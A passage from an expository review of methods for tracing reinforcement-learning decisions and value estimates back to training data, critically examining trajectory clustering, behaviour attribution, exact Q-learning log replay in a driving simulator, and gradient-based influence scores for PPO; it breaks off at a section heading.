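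Other researchers have extended the data checks without asking experts to judge individual records. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, used influence functions to find the small changes to the data that would most distort an estimate. In their tests, which used linear value functions, changing 3% to 5% of the states was enough to cause an error of more than 340% in an HIV simulation. Accidental errors would rarely combine so badly, but the result suggests that testing one record at a time reveals little about the damage a few percent of bad data could do.

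Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo (2024), in *Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation*, sort patients' states into categories people can understand, such as a high or low viral load. They then identify the categories that make the estimate most unstable, so that someone can change or remove them. An expert can therefore review a whole group of records together, which may suit large datasets better than reviewing single transitions.

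*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) notes that earlier influence methods for off-policy evaluation cover only neighbour-based and linear Q-functions. It offers a method for neural networks, but the method is used to find experiences that affect an agent's performance, and no expert judges whether the records are sound. Ji and colleagues expect their inspection method to work with neural networks too, although they tested it on patients grouped into 750 fixed states.

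None of these studies combines removing individual records with expert review for a neural estimator, or for a clinical dataset larger than the one from 2020. A larger dataset would also need a different threshold. Removing one record will rarely change an estimate from 20,000 patients by 5%, so almost any estimate would pass, including one with severe confounding.

Researchers would eventually have to measure how patients do under the policy to find out whether expert corrections bring an estimate closer to the truth. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends doing this in stages. Researchers would first test a policy on old records and in simulations, then on data from elsewhere, and then run it in a hospital without affecting care. Limited use by clinicians and a controlled trial would follow if the risks were acceptable.

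## Tracing a decision to groups of training trajectories

Gottesman and colleagues looked for the records behind an estimate of a policy's value. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues instead tried to explain an agent's choice of action by finding the smallest set of training trajectories without which the agent would have acted differently.

Finding that set exactly could mean retraining the agent on every subset of the data, and 60 trajectories have more than a quintillion subsets. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore sort the trajectories into about ten groups and remove one group at a time. Grouping also helps when trajectories are redundant, such as the robot's three trips to the strong charger, because removing them together shows their joint effect.

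### The five steps

The method is for offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is still there to retrain on:

1. **Encode the trajectories.** A neural network trained on sequences reads each trajectory's observations, actions and rewards and produces a vector for each item. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory.
2. **Cluster them.** An algorithm called X-means puts trajectories with similar vectors together and chooses the number of clusters itself.
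3. **Summarise each dataset as one vector.** Add up the vectors of all its trajectories, divide by a constant and apply a softmax, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Do this for the full dataset and for each version with one cluster missing.
4. **Retrain without each cluster.** Use the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as for the original agent.
5. **Attribute the decision.** In the state of interest, compare each retrained agent's action with the original agent's. Choose the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, choose the one whose removal changed the dataset's summary vector least.

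The user then sees three trajectories from the chosen cluster, picked because they resemble the current situation. The removal test covers only the cluster as a whole, so any one of the three might have had no effect on the decision.

The summary vector is a strange way to measure how much data is missing. Suppose the vectors have two features, the dataset's sum is (2, 1), and the constants are all 1. The softmax turns that sum into (0.73, 0.27). Removing a cluster with a sum of (1, 0) leaves (1, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5). Removing a cluster with a sum of (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which becomes (0.73, 0.27) again, because a softmax depends only on the differences between features. Removing the second cluster would therefore count as no change, even though it could contain most of the data. Counting the removed transitions would be simpler and closer to the stated aim of finding the smallest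 set.

### One attribution in a grid world

In the smallest test, an agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding walls and lava. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal, -1 for falling into lava and -0.1 for every other step. Deshmukh and colleagues collected 60 trajectories from other agents and grouped them into 10 clusters. They describe cluster 3 as mid-grid journeys to a goal and cluster 9 as falls into lava.

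Suppose the agent moves right in some cell, and three of the ten retrained agents take a different action there. The actions below are made up, but the data distances come from the paper and are scaled so that the largest is 1.

| Cluster removed | New action | Action distance | Data distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | down | 1 | 0.0111 |
| 6 | up | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | down | 1 | 0.1745 |
| any other | right | 0 | not needed |

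Clusters 3, 6 and 9 tie on the action, so the method attributes the decision to cluster 6, whose removal changes the summary vector least. If the agent retrained without cluster 6 had also gone right, the method would have attributed the decision to cluster 3.

The tie-break matters a lot in the real results. Removing cluster 9 changed the agent's action in about 14% of cells, as much as removing any other cluster, but cluster 9 received no attributions. Cluster 6 received 50%, cluster 3 received 37.5% and cluster 4 received 12.5%. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight decisions.

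The printed algorithm also always names a cluster, even when no single cluster's removal changes the agent's action. The rates of changed actions are multiples of 1/49, which suggests a grid of 49 cells. The ten removals changed 40 actions in total, so in at least nine cells no removal changed the action. In those cells, all ten clusters tie at zero and the algorithm picks cluster 6.

### Influence from a distance

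Deshmukh and colleagues' main example is the agent's decision to go right in cell (1, 1). Only one of the three trajectories they offer to explain it passes through that cell. They conclude that distant experiences can significantly influence a decision.

Distant trajectories can certainly influence a decision. The reward at the end of the robot's corridor changed the value of a door in the hall, and a neural network can carry information between places that no trajectory connects. But the example with three trajectories is weak evidence of this, because the researchers removed their whole cluster at once. The trajectory through (1, 1) could have caused the entire change. Retraining with only the two distant trajectories removed would have tested their influence directly.

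In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. They too judged the original evidence for distant influence weak, but confirmed the effect in the grid world with their own numerical measure.

Looking only at the chosen action can also hide a cluster's effect. Suppose the original agent goes right in a cell, but an agent retrained without the cluster values all four actions there equally. The cluster mattered, because without it the agent has no reason to prefer going right. But the retrained agent's action depends on how its program breaks ties, and if the program picks right, the method records no change. Comparing the values of the actions as well would avoid this.

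### Seaquest and HalfCheetah

The larger tests used a video game and a simulated robot. In the game, Seaquest, a submarine shoots at enemies and must surface for oxygen. Deshmukh and colleagues split 717 Seaquest trajectories into 30-step pieces and obtained eight clusters. The robot, HalfCheetah, is a two-legged runner that an agent controls by setting the torque at six joints. They split 1,000 HalfCheetah trajectories into 25-step pieces and obtained ten clusters. They trained the agents with versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy alongside a value function.

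The HalfCheetah example shows why these explanations are appealing. Six torques between −1 and 1 mean little to most people, but the method attributed one set of them to recordings of the cheetah getting up from the floor. In Seaquest, it attributed a move to the left to recordings of the submarine turning to face enemies coming from the left.

The full results for Seaquest are less convincing. The starting value below is the total reward that a learned value function predicts from the start of the game.

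| Cluster removed | Starting value | Actions changed | Data distance | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4.0% |

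The retrained agent disagrees with the original about nine times out of ten, whichever cluster is missing. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents choosing uniformly at random would disagree 94.4% of the time. By this measure, the retrained agents have very little in common with the original, although each trained on most of the same data.

The actions may be easy to change because the choice often matters little. According to the original agent's Q-values, the actions chosen by the retrained agents differed in value from its own choices by only 1.6 to 1.9 points on average, about 2% of the starting value. When 18 actions are nearly equal, a small disturbance during training can change which one has the highest value.

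All the removals change about the same share of actions, so that column is little help in telling which cluster matters. The attributions mostly follow the data distance. Excluding cluster 3, a cluster's share of attributions never rises as its distance grows. But the tie-break can't fully explain the attributions. If every changed action counted as equally different, cluster 5 would be chosen whenever its removal changed the action, which is over 90% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues presumably used a finer measure of how far apart two actions are, but they say only that they assume one exists.

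Removing cluster 3 reduced the starting value from 86 to 3 and changed more actions than removing any other cluster, yet cluster 3 received the fewest attributions. An engineer who relied on the attributions would therefore pay the least attention to the data that seemed to affect the agent's value estimate most.

The two clusters with the most attributions have the opposite problem, because removing either one raised the starting value. The attributions could still be right, since data can affect an action without improving the policy. Cluster 5 consists of the submarine exploding after a collision. An agent trained on fewer explosions may underestimate the danger, and so predict a higher score but crash more often. Standard SAC also tends to overestimate the value of actions that a fixed dataset doesn't cover, and removing data leaves more actions uncovered. Playing games with the retrained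 agents would have shown whether they did better.

The original agent's starting value matches or exceeds those of the agents trained without a cluster only in the grid world, although Deshmukh and colleagues write that it does so in all three environments. In HalfCheetah, removing cluster 3, 5 or 7 raised the starting value from 131.5 to 133.5, 138.8 or 135.7, respectively. Cluster 7 also received the most attributions in HalfCheetah (20%), although removing it changed the torques less than most other removals did.

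They also argue that the method works because the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's tend to choose actions to which the original agent assigns low values. In Seaquest, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.45, and it is negative among the seven clusters other than cluster 3.

### Other algorithms and games

To check whether the results depend on the learning algorithm, Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest analysis with discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which is designed for offline data. Clusters 5 and 7 again received the most attributions, with 32% and 24%. The team takes this as a sign that the method is reliable.

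Some agreement is to be expected, because the data distances depend only on the dataset and the encoder, so they favour the same clusters under both algorithms. The eight rates of changed actions in the BCQ table also match those in the SAC table to four decimal places. Two different algorithms would very rarely produce such a match, so someone probably copied the column by mistake. The results do differ for cluster 3. Removing it eliminated nearly all of the starting value under SAC but lowered it by only 19% under BCQ, less than most other removals did.

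Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, shows a similar pattern. Agents there have four actions, so random choices would disagree 75% of the time, and the retrained agents disagreed with the original 67% to 76% of the time. The cluster with the most attributions (31%) shows the player losing a life. Deshmukh and colleagues find this insightful because losing a life is important in the game. But this cluster has the smallest data distance, and removing it changed fewer actions than removing any of the other ten.

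### The missing control

Deshmukh and colleagues report no comparison with an agent retrained on the full data with another random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of training examples. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how many of the actions changed because the cluster was missing and how many would have changed in any new training run.

Starting every agent from the same weights removes only part of this randomness. Leaving out a cluster changes the training batches from the first updates onwards. Each update affects the next, so small differences can grow until the agents choose different actions.

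The published figures don't show how often a second agent trained on all the Seaquest data would disagree with the original. If it also disagreed 92% of the time, the table would contain almost no evidence that any particular cluster affects the agent's actions. If it disagreed only 10% of the time, the missing data would be the obvious explanation for most of the changes in the table.

Testing more clusters makes a false attribution more likely. Suppose that in some state, 60% of training runs produce an agent that goes left, whichever cluster is missing. If the original agent goes left, each retrained agent has a 40% chance of doing something else, so the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The method would nearly always attribute the decision to some cluster, even though none of them influenced it.

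A better test would train several agents on the full data and several without each cluster. If nine of ten agents go left with the full data and only two of ten do without cluster 3, that is good evidence that cluster 3 matters for this decision. Another useful control is to remove a random group of the same size, as Nautiyal did with a language model. These controls would require dozens of training runs. When a complete log exists and the agent is simple enough, replaying the log exactly avoids the randomness.

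### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Code was available only for the grid world, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout experiments and added another Atari game, Q*bert. Their results for the starting value varied between environments, but they think the results broadly support the claim that less data lowers this value.

In the grid world, they found that the clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviours, as Deshmukh and colleagues had reported, but they could not confirm this for Seaquest or HalfCheetah. A user can understand an explanation such as "this came from cluster 5" only if cluster 5 has a recognisable theme. They also confirmed distant influence only in the grid world.

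Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more favourable and reported that the method works in the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They also used the original code for the grid world and wrote their own for the other two. They tried another clustering method and added a ranking of the trajectories within each cluster. People found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

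The ranking addresses a real weakness, since a cluster can contain far more trajectories than anyone would look at. But a successful reproduction doesn't rule out retraining noise as the source of the explanations. The procedure attributes every decision to a cluster, even if no cluster made a difference, so a reproduction can yield plausible explanations without showing that they are correct.

### From trajectories to shorter behaviours

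Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to cut trajectories where the behaviour changes. A single game of Seaquest can include diving, shooting, surfacing for air and exploding, so tracing a decision to the whole game explains little. Cutting the game every 30 steps gives shorter pieces but can split a manoeuvre in half.

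A neural network reads sequences of up to 60 states and actions and gives each step one of a fixed number of codes. There are 16 codes for a small grid world and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. The network learns the codes by using them to predict the states that follow, without looking at rewards. Similar moments can still get different codes, so Rishav and colleagues build a graph of the codes and divide it into groups with spectral clustering, which looks for parts of a graph with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Each group is a behaviour. The strength of the link from code i to code j is

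$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert^2$$

The first term is how often code j follows code i, and the second is meant to keep similar codes together. As printed, the second term does the opposite, because the squared distance is larger for codes that differ more. This may be a misprint, since the resulting behaviours look sensible.

To attribute an action, Rishav and colleagues train a separate model for each behaviour to imitate the agent's data within it. They then compare each model's output in the current state with the agent's action and choose the behaviour whose model comes closest. They measure closeness by mean squared difference for HalfCheetah's six torques and by cross-entropy for games with discrete actions. Cross-entropy is small when a model gives high probability to the actions the agent is likely to take.

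Suppose the submarine is certain to go left. If the model for "moving left" gives that action a probability of 0.7 and the model for "filling oxygen" gives it 0.2, their cross-entropies are −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The method attributes the action to "moving left" because its cross-entropy is lower. "Moving left" is one of the ten behaviours found in Seaquest, but it is a nearly circular explanation for moving left. Attributing the move to "filling oxygen" would be more informative because it would suggest a purpose.

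This method doesn't retrain the agent, so retraining noise can't affect it in the same way, but it also lacks the removal test. It finds the behaviour that an action most resembles, which may not be the data from which the agent learned the action. If a programmer had written the submarine's policy by hand, without training data, the method would still attribute each action to a behaviour in the dataset. The closest match may also come from an imitation model with little basis for its prediction, such as one trained only on steps near the surface that has to predict an action on the seabed.

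Rishav and colleagues found 12 behaviours in a grid world with lava and two goals, and ten each in Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Some are easy to recognise, such as crossing lava, filling oxygen or preparing to jump. Others are vague, including three in Seaquest labelled "exploration variety". The researchers attribute these three to data from partly trained agents that still tried many things. They acknowledge that behaviours overlap when an environment is very random, and that the meaning of some clusters is hard to verify by eye.

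The tests in this first version, from March 2025, consist mostly of pictures. Rishav and colleagues looked at the clusters, named them and showed that some attributed actions fit the names. They report high accuracy without giving a rate, and it isn't clear what the correct answers would be. They also set λ, which balances the two terms of the formula, to a value that made the clusters easy for people to interpret, so the clusters' interpretability isn't independent evidence that the method works.

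In a revised version, also from 2025, Rishav and colleagues tested their method in four environments and compared it with others that attribute actions to whole trajectories. Theirs did better on fidelity, cluster coherence and human preference. Fidelity normally means how well an explanation matches what an agent does, and an explanation can match closely without any causal link to the data. Researchers could test for such a link here too by training several agents with all the data and several without any "filling oxygen" segments, then checking whether the second group still surfaces for air.

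## Replaying a training log without selected experiences

Irfan and colleagues avoid the noise of retraining an agent by rerunning its log of Q-learning updates with some of them omitted or changed. Their method, D'BEAST, tests whether an agent's decisions depend on its bad experiences, which they define as training transitions that involve a safety or task event, such as colliding or running off the road.

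### Why the replay is exact

Chance affects Q-learning only through the agent's choice of action, which is sometimes random, and the environment's response, which may vary for the same action. The log records both. The update itself involves no chance, since it uses only the current table, the logged transition, the step size and the discount factor. Applying the same updates in the same order to the same initial table therefore gives the same final table.

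The replay also includes the indirect effects of an edit. Each update uses the next state's current value in the replayed table, so a change in one state's value can spread to the states that lead to it. This is how removing the robot's first arrival at the strong charger halved the value of a door in another room.

The logged transitions stay the same, so the replay does not capture anything the agent would have done differently after the edit. In Rege's terms, skipping an update gives the experience a learning weight of zero but keeps it in the agent's history. A neural network would need approximate estimates of influence, and those estimates would need their own accuracy checks.

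### Removing an experience or only its penalty

Irfan and colleagues replay the log in three ways. The full replay applies every update. The skip replay omits the updates for bad experiences. The neutralised replay keeps those updates but gives each one the reward the agent would have received without the event.

A crash can lower an action's value even without a penalty, because it ends the episode and the agent loses all the reward it could have collected afterward. The Q-learning target normally includes the discounted value of the next state, but the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows that value multiplied by (1 − terminated), which is zero when the episode has ended.

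Suppose driving straight has a value of 10 in some state. The car then runs off the road, which ends the episode. The penalty is 20, the ordinary reward is 0, and the step size is one half.

| Replay | New value of driving straight on | Choice if braking is worth 4 | Choice if braking is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 + ½(−20 − 10) = −5 | brake | brake |
| Neutralised | 10 + ½(0 − 10) = 5 | straight on | brake |
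| Skip | 10 | straight on | straight on |

If braking is worth 4, the agent brakes only because of the penalty, but if it is worth 8, the end of the episode is enough to make the agent brake.

Ending the episode can make an action more valuable. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 50 steps away, crashing without a penalty is the quickest way to stop losing reward, so the neutralised agent would learn to crash.

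### Six small problems

Before turning to driving, Irfan and colleagues tried the three replays on six classic problems, including Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake, Taxi and Mountain Car.

Under the standard rules in the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a player crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the player back to the start. If the Q-table starts at zero and the replay skips every fall, the step off the cliff keeps its value of zero, while the values of the safe steps all become negative. The agent would step off the cliff, return to the start and repeat this forever. Irfan and colleagues report that skipped actions in this problem can keep their optimistic initial values.

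Neutralising the falls has a much milder effect. A fall then gives a reward of only −1, but the player still has to start again. The shortest safe route takes 13 steps, so without discounting, the first step of that route is worth −13 and stepping off the cliff at the start is worth −14. An agent with enough data would still avoid the cliff, but the difference between the two values would be 1 instead of 100.

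When a skip replay fails, the table's initial values may be part of the reason. If they had been −200, the skipped step would have had a lower value than the safe ones, and the agent would have avoided the cliff without learning from any fall.

Taxi has the same weakness. The Farama Foundation's *Taxi* lists a penalty of 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off a passenger, and 1 for an ordinary step. Neutralising makes the illegal attempt count as an ordinary wasted step. Skipping can leave it with the highest value in the table, and because the attempt changes nothing, the taxi could repeat it until time runs out.

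The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* serves as a control. Falling through a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, the same as for an ordinary step, so there is no penalty to remove and the neutralised replay should match the full one. Skipping the falls can still distort the learned values, because the ice is slippery and the same action has several outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a hole a third of the time and otherwise to a square worth 0.6. Its value is about 0.4, ignoring the discount. Skipping the falls leaves only the safe outcomes in the average, which raises the value to 0.6.

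The standard version in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the flag, so there is no special event to label as bad. Irfan and colleagues therefore added a penalty zone.

### Driving in CARLA

The main study used CARLA, an open-source simulator with digital streets, buildings and vehicles. *CARLA* (2017) introduced it for research on self-driving cars and used it to compare three approaches, including reinforcement learning. Irfan and colleagues reduced each driving situation to seven features with discrete values, so that a Q-table could cover them. The agent learned in six stages, and a teacher sometimes chose the action. Bad experiences made up 14% to 32% of the updates in each stage.

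On the full driving task, the agent with all its experience reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts. After either the skip replay or the neutralised replay, it reached the goal from none. This comparison covers only the final 1,200 episodes, so it doesn't test the effect of bad experiences from earlier training.

The edits had a clear effect in three of the six stages. They made little difference in the other three, presumably because ordinary rewards were enough to rank the actions there. The agent therefore needed its bad experiences for only some of what it learned, including the full task.

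Skipping up to a third of the updates might damage a policy whatever those updates contain. Irfan and colleagues did not compare their result with removing an equal number of ordinary updates, though Nautiyal made this kind of comparison with a language model's responses. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the number of edits. The neutralised replay kept every update and still produced a policy that never reached the goal, so loss of data can't explain that result. But the replay changed the reward in a large share of updates, and changing as many ordinary rewards by similar amounts might also have ruined the policy.

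They also trained each stage only once. The 40 starts show that one table works from many positions on the road, but a table from another training run could depend on its crashes to a different degree.

### Finding a small group behind one decision

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues took 47 situations from shortly before one of the edited policies failed. In each, the trained agent preferred one action and the failing policy preferred another. They looked for a small group of bad experiences to explain the difference, and counted a group as an explanation if skipping or neutralising it made the trained agent switch to the failing policy's action.

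The search has to consider groups of experiences because removing one at a time can miss a joint effect, as it did for the robot with two doors. Suppose the candidates for removal are the robot's three arrivals at the strong charger, and the value of the right door stays at 0.2.

| Arrivals skipped | Value of the left door | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | left |
| first | 0.225 | left |
| second | 0.3375 | left |
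| third | 0.45 | left |
| first and third | 0.225 | left |
| second and third | 0.3375 | left |
| first and second | 0 | right |

The smallest group that changes the choice is the first and second arrivals together. With three candidates, it is easy to check every combination. A real log has far more candidates, but a Q-table lets us rule out many of them in advance. An update can affect a decision only if it changed the value of one of the competing actions or of a state they lead to.

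Skipping or neutralising a small group of experiences made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action in 46 of the 47 cases. A large enough group will always do this, because skipping all the bad experiences produces the skip policy and neutralising all of them produces the neutralised policy. The median group size is therefore more informative than the number of successes. It was one, so a single logged experience was enough in at least half the cases.

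A single crash can matter this much because it makes the agent less likely to try the same action in that state again, so the table entry for that state and action may get few later updates to dilute the crash's effect. Each later update of that entry multiplies the crash's direct effect by one minus the step size. With a step size of 0.1, about 35% of the effect remains after ten more updates and 0.5% after 50.

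### One run off the road

Omitting just one instance of driving off the road from the replayed training log reversed the agent's choice at a junction. Keeping that instance but removing its penalty shows how far the effects of the event and its penalty can be separated.

| Version of the log | Value of left and brake minus value of straight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.14 | left and brake |
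| Penalty removed | 0.48 | left and brake |
| Experience skipped | −1.49 | straight on |

The run off the road raises the margin by 1.97, from −1.49 to 0.48, even without its penalty. This increase comes from the ordinary reward and the end of the episode. The penalty adds another 5.66, about three quarters of the total increase.

The car would brake at this junction even without the penalty, but the penalty makes its preference for braking much stronger. On the full task, removing all the penalties left an agent that never reached the goal, so this junction is a poor guide to how much penalties matter elsewhere.

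Earlier methods also separate the effects of different rewards. Saulières describes reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value by type of reward, so a user can see whether one action is better because it avoids collisions or because it reaches the goal sooner. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains an extra model for each source of reward alongside the agent. Each model learns from the size of its own reward, ignoring the sign, and estimates how strongly that source affects a state. The method can then produce an explanation, for example that going up risks a fall down the stairs.

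Such an explanation may be all a passenger needs, and it doesn't require a log, but it can't identify the particular fall behind a decision. When a crash ends an episode before the car reaches the goal, reward decomposition shows the loss as a lower value for the goal reward, without connecting it to the crash. Replaying the log with and without the crash shows that connection directly.

### Other experiences and a change of driver

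Irfan and colleagues compared the explaining groups with other experiences. Removing random experiences never changed the agent's choice, but this test is easy to pass if they come from the whole log, since most will concern other parts of the road. Removing ordinary experiences, meaning those without a safety or task event, changed 6 of 26 decisions, so some of the explained decisions also depend on ordinary experiences. An explanation that mentions only a crash may therefore be correct but incomplete.

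Another test checked whether the explaining experiences help the agent drive. A failing policy drove ten runs up to the explained decision, and then the trained agent took over, once with its complete table and once with a table rebuilt by replaying the training log without those experiences. One run departed from its earlier course before the handover, which left nine valid cases.

With the complete table, the agent reached the goal in three of the nine cases. Without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine, with the same event and after the same number of steps as the failing policy. This repetition suggests that the three successes weren't luck, although the excluded run shows that runs in the simulator aren't always repeatable. In the six cases where the agent failed even with the complete table, the explained decision came only one to four steps before the car left the road,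 too late to recover.

Nine cases from one set of starting positions is a small sample, and Irfan and colleagues had already used those positions earlier in the study. The handover was still a useful test, because the trained agent had rarely passed through the explained states when it drove by itself. The explanations therefore mostly describe what the agent would do if it were on a failing policy's path. That would help an engineer who wants to know whether the car can recover from a mistake, but a passenger asking about an ordinary turn would need explanations of states the agent normally visits.

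### Penalised experiences that support a good policy

When the agent crashes, it learns that an action is worth less than it had estimated. If the action really is dangerous, this improves the policy, even though the experience earned a bad reward. Cleaning this agent's data by removing every penalized experience would therefore badly damage its policy.

In other agents, removing bad moments can help. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* estimates which experiences harm an agent's performance and deletes their effect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this raised the average return of the two worst of ten training runs from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling. The two results are compatible because, as Irfan and colleagues point out, the sign of an experience's reward doesn't determine the sign of its influence.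 A robot can learn from a fall to avoid a bad movement, but the fall can also lower the value it assigns to a good movement that came just before. The only way to tell which effect an experience had is to remove it and measure the result.

### Near ties and coarse states

The junction's margin of 6.14 is unusually large. In one set of runs on the full task, the median margin between the two best actions was 0.009. When two values are this close, almost any edit that affects one of them can reverse the choice, so some of the very small explaining groups may reflect a near tie more than an important experience. Reporting the margin before and after the edit, as the junction example does, would help readers tell these cases apart.

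A few of the 47 decisions had even less support. In five, the agent had never updated the value of the action it preferred. It chose that action because the other actions had lower values, and the crashes that lowered them are a reasonable explanation for the choice. Four decisions were exact ties, which the program settled by the order in which it listed the actions.

Two physically different situations can have the same values for all seven features, so they share an entry in the table. The agent's decision at the junction might therefore result from running off the road in a place that looks quite different to a person. The replay would still correctly identify that event as the cause, since the agent can't tell the two places apart, but a user watching a recording of it might not see the connection.

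More features would separate such places, but the table would grow quickly. With five possible values per feature, seven features would give about 78,000 states and ten would give almost ten million. Most of those states would never appear in the log, so the agent would have no experience to explain its choices in them.

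## Estimating influence in neural-network agents

In principle, an engineer could measure an experience's influence on a deep agent, one that stores its policy or Q-values in a neural network, by retraining the agent without that experience, but doing this for every experience takes too long. An agent that stores one experience per update ends up with as many experiences as updates, so retraining once for each experience takes the square of the original number of updates. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* gives the usual number of updates as between a thousand and a million. For a simulated humanoid robot, it estimates that retraining would take 462 days if experiences were removed in blocks of 5,000. Removing them one by one would take more than 6,000 years.

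Influence functions are a poor substitute because they assume that training has converged to a minimum, and an online agent's data keep changing with its policy. Bootstrapping, the use of an agent's own value estimates as training targets, also spreads the effect of each removed transition to other states.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate influence without retraining. One approach compares the direction in which training on each experience moves the network's weights with the direction that would strengthen a chosen behaviour. Another builds the agent so that, for any given experience, some parts never train directly on it.

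### Scoring the records of one training round

Hu and colleagues developed their method for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online algorithm. In each round of PPO, the agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps, 2,048 in their standard tests, and records each one. The algorithm then goes through these records ten times in batches of 64, making 320 updates, and starts the next round with new records.

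Each record holds the state, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave the action, the estimated value of the state and an advantage estimate. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from that state. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. For one record, it tries to increase

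$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage estimate and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε set to 0.2, a record with a positive advantage stops affecting the policy once its action has become 20% more likely.

The influence score takes four steps:

1. Choose a target function f, which measures what you want to explain.
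2. Compute the gradient of f, the direction of weight change that would raise f fastest.
3. Compute the gradient of the PPO objective for one record, the direction in which that record pushes the weights.
4. Multiply the two gradients component by component and add up the products. Sum the result over all the updates in the round that used the record.

As a formula, the score of record i is

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, i \in \text{batch } j} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

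where $\theta_j$ stands for the weights at update j and L for the PPO objective. The dot product is useful because a small step along a record's gradient changes f by roughly the step size times that product. This approach is an adaptation of TracIn, a method from supervised learning.

Hu and colleagues use two versions of the target f. To explain an action, f is the logarithm of the action's probability in the state of interest. To find which records help the agent earn reward, f is the average of $\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)$ over a set of reference records, which serves as a proxy for the expected return. A positive score means that the record raised the target, whereas under the removal convention a helpful record has a negative influence.

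### An example with two weights

Suppose a policy has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, describe each state. The policy goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. Both weights start at zero, so the chance of going left is 50% in every state.

The state of interest is the hall, with features (1, 1). At these weights, the gradient of the log-probability of going left is half the state's features, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for the hall. The gradient for going right has the opposite sign. A record's gradient is its advantage times the gradient for its action.

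| Record | Features | Action | Advantage | Gradient | Score | Chance of left in the hall without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | left | +0.8 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 50% |
| B | (1, 0) | right | −0.8 | (0.4, 0) | 0.2 | 55% |
| C | (1, −1) | left | +0.8 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 60% |
| D | (0, 1) | right | +0.8 | (0, −0.4) | −0.2 | 65% |

One update that sums all four gradients with a step size of 0.5 raises the chance of going left in the hall to 60%. Record B helps even though it comes from a different room and a different action, because the bad result from going right there lowers the policy's general tendency to go right. Record C changes the weights as much as Record A does, but its two changes cancel out in the hall.

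The scores rank the removals correctly and roughly match their effects. For record A, the score predicts that removal would lower the log-probability by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the true drop is 0.18. A real round has 320 updates, and removing a record from an early one changes the weights used to compute every later gradient. The score leaves out this effect and any effect on later rounds.

### The buffer as its own test set

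In supervised learning, a researcher can score training examples by how much they help on a fixed test set. An online agent has no fixed test set because the states it visits depend on its policy. Hu and colleagues therefore use the round's own records as the reference for the return target, which requires no extra interaction with the environment.

This choice makes the score a measure of how well a record agrees with the buffer as a whole. At the start of a round, the gradient of the return target is the average of the policy gradients of all the records in the buffer, and a record gets a negative score if its own gradient points against that average. Records with negative scores are likely to be the wrong ones if most advantage estimates are about right, but if most are wrong, filtering could remove the correct records. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can become unreliable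 when PPO itself fails to improve the policy. In round 9 of a driving task, for example, the unfiltered update made the agent worse, and removing the records with negative scores made it worse still.

They compared the scores with better advantage estimates in a four-by-four version of FrozenLake without slippery ice. The grid is small enough for the agent to try the same action in the same state many times, so averaging the outcomes gives a good estimate. The lowest-scoring records tended to have large errors, often with the wrong sign. In some, a step away from the goal had a positive advantage. The same fault appeared in MiniGrid, a navigation task in which the agent sees only nearby squares.

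### Fidelity to real removals

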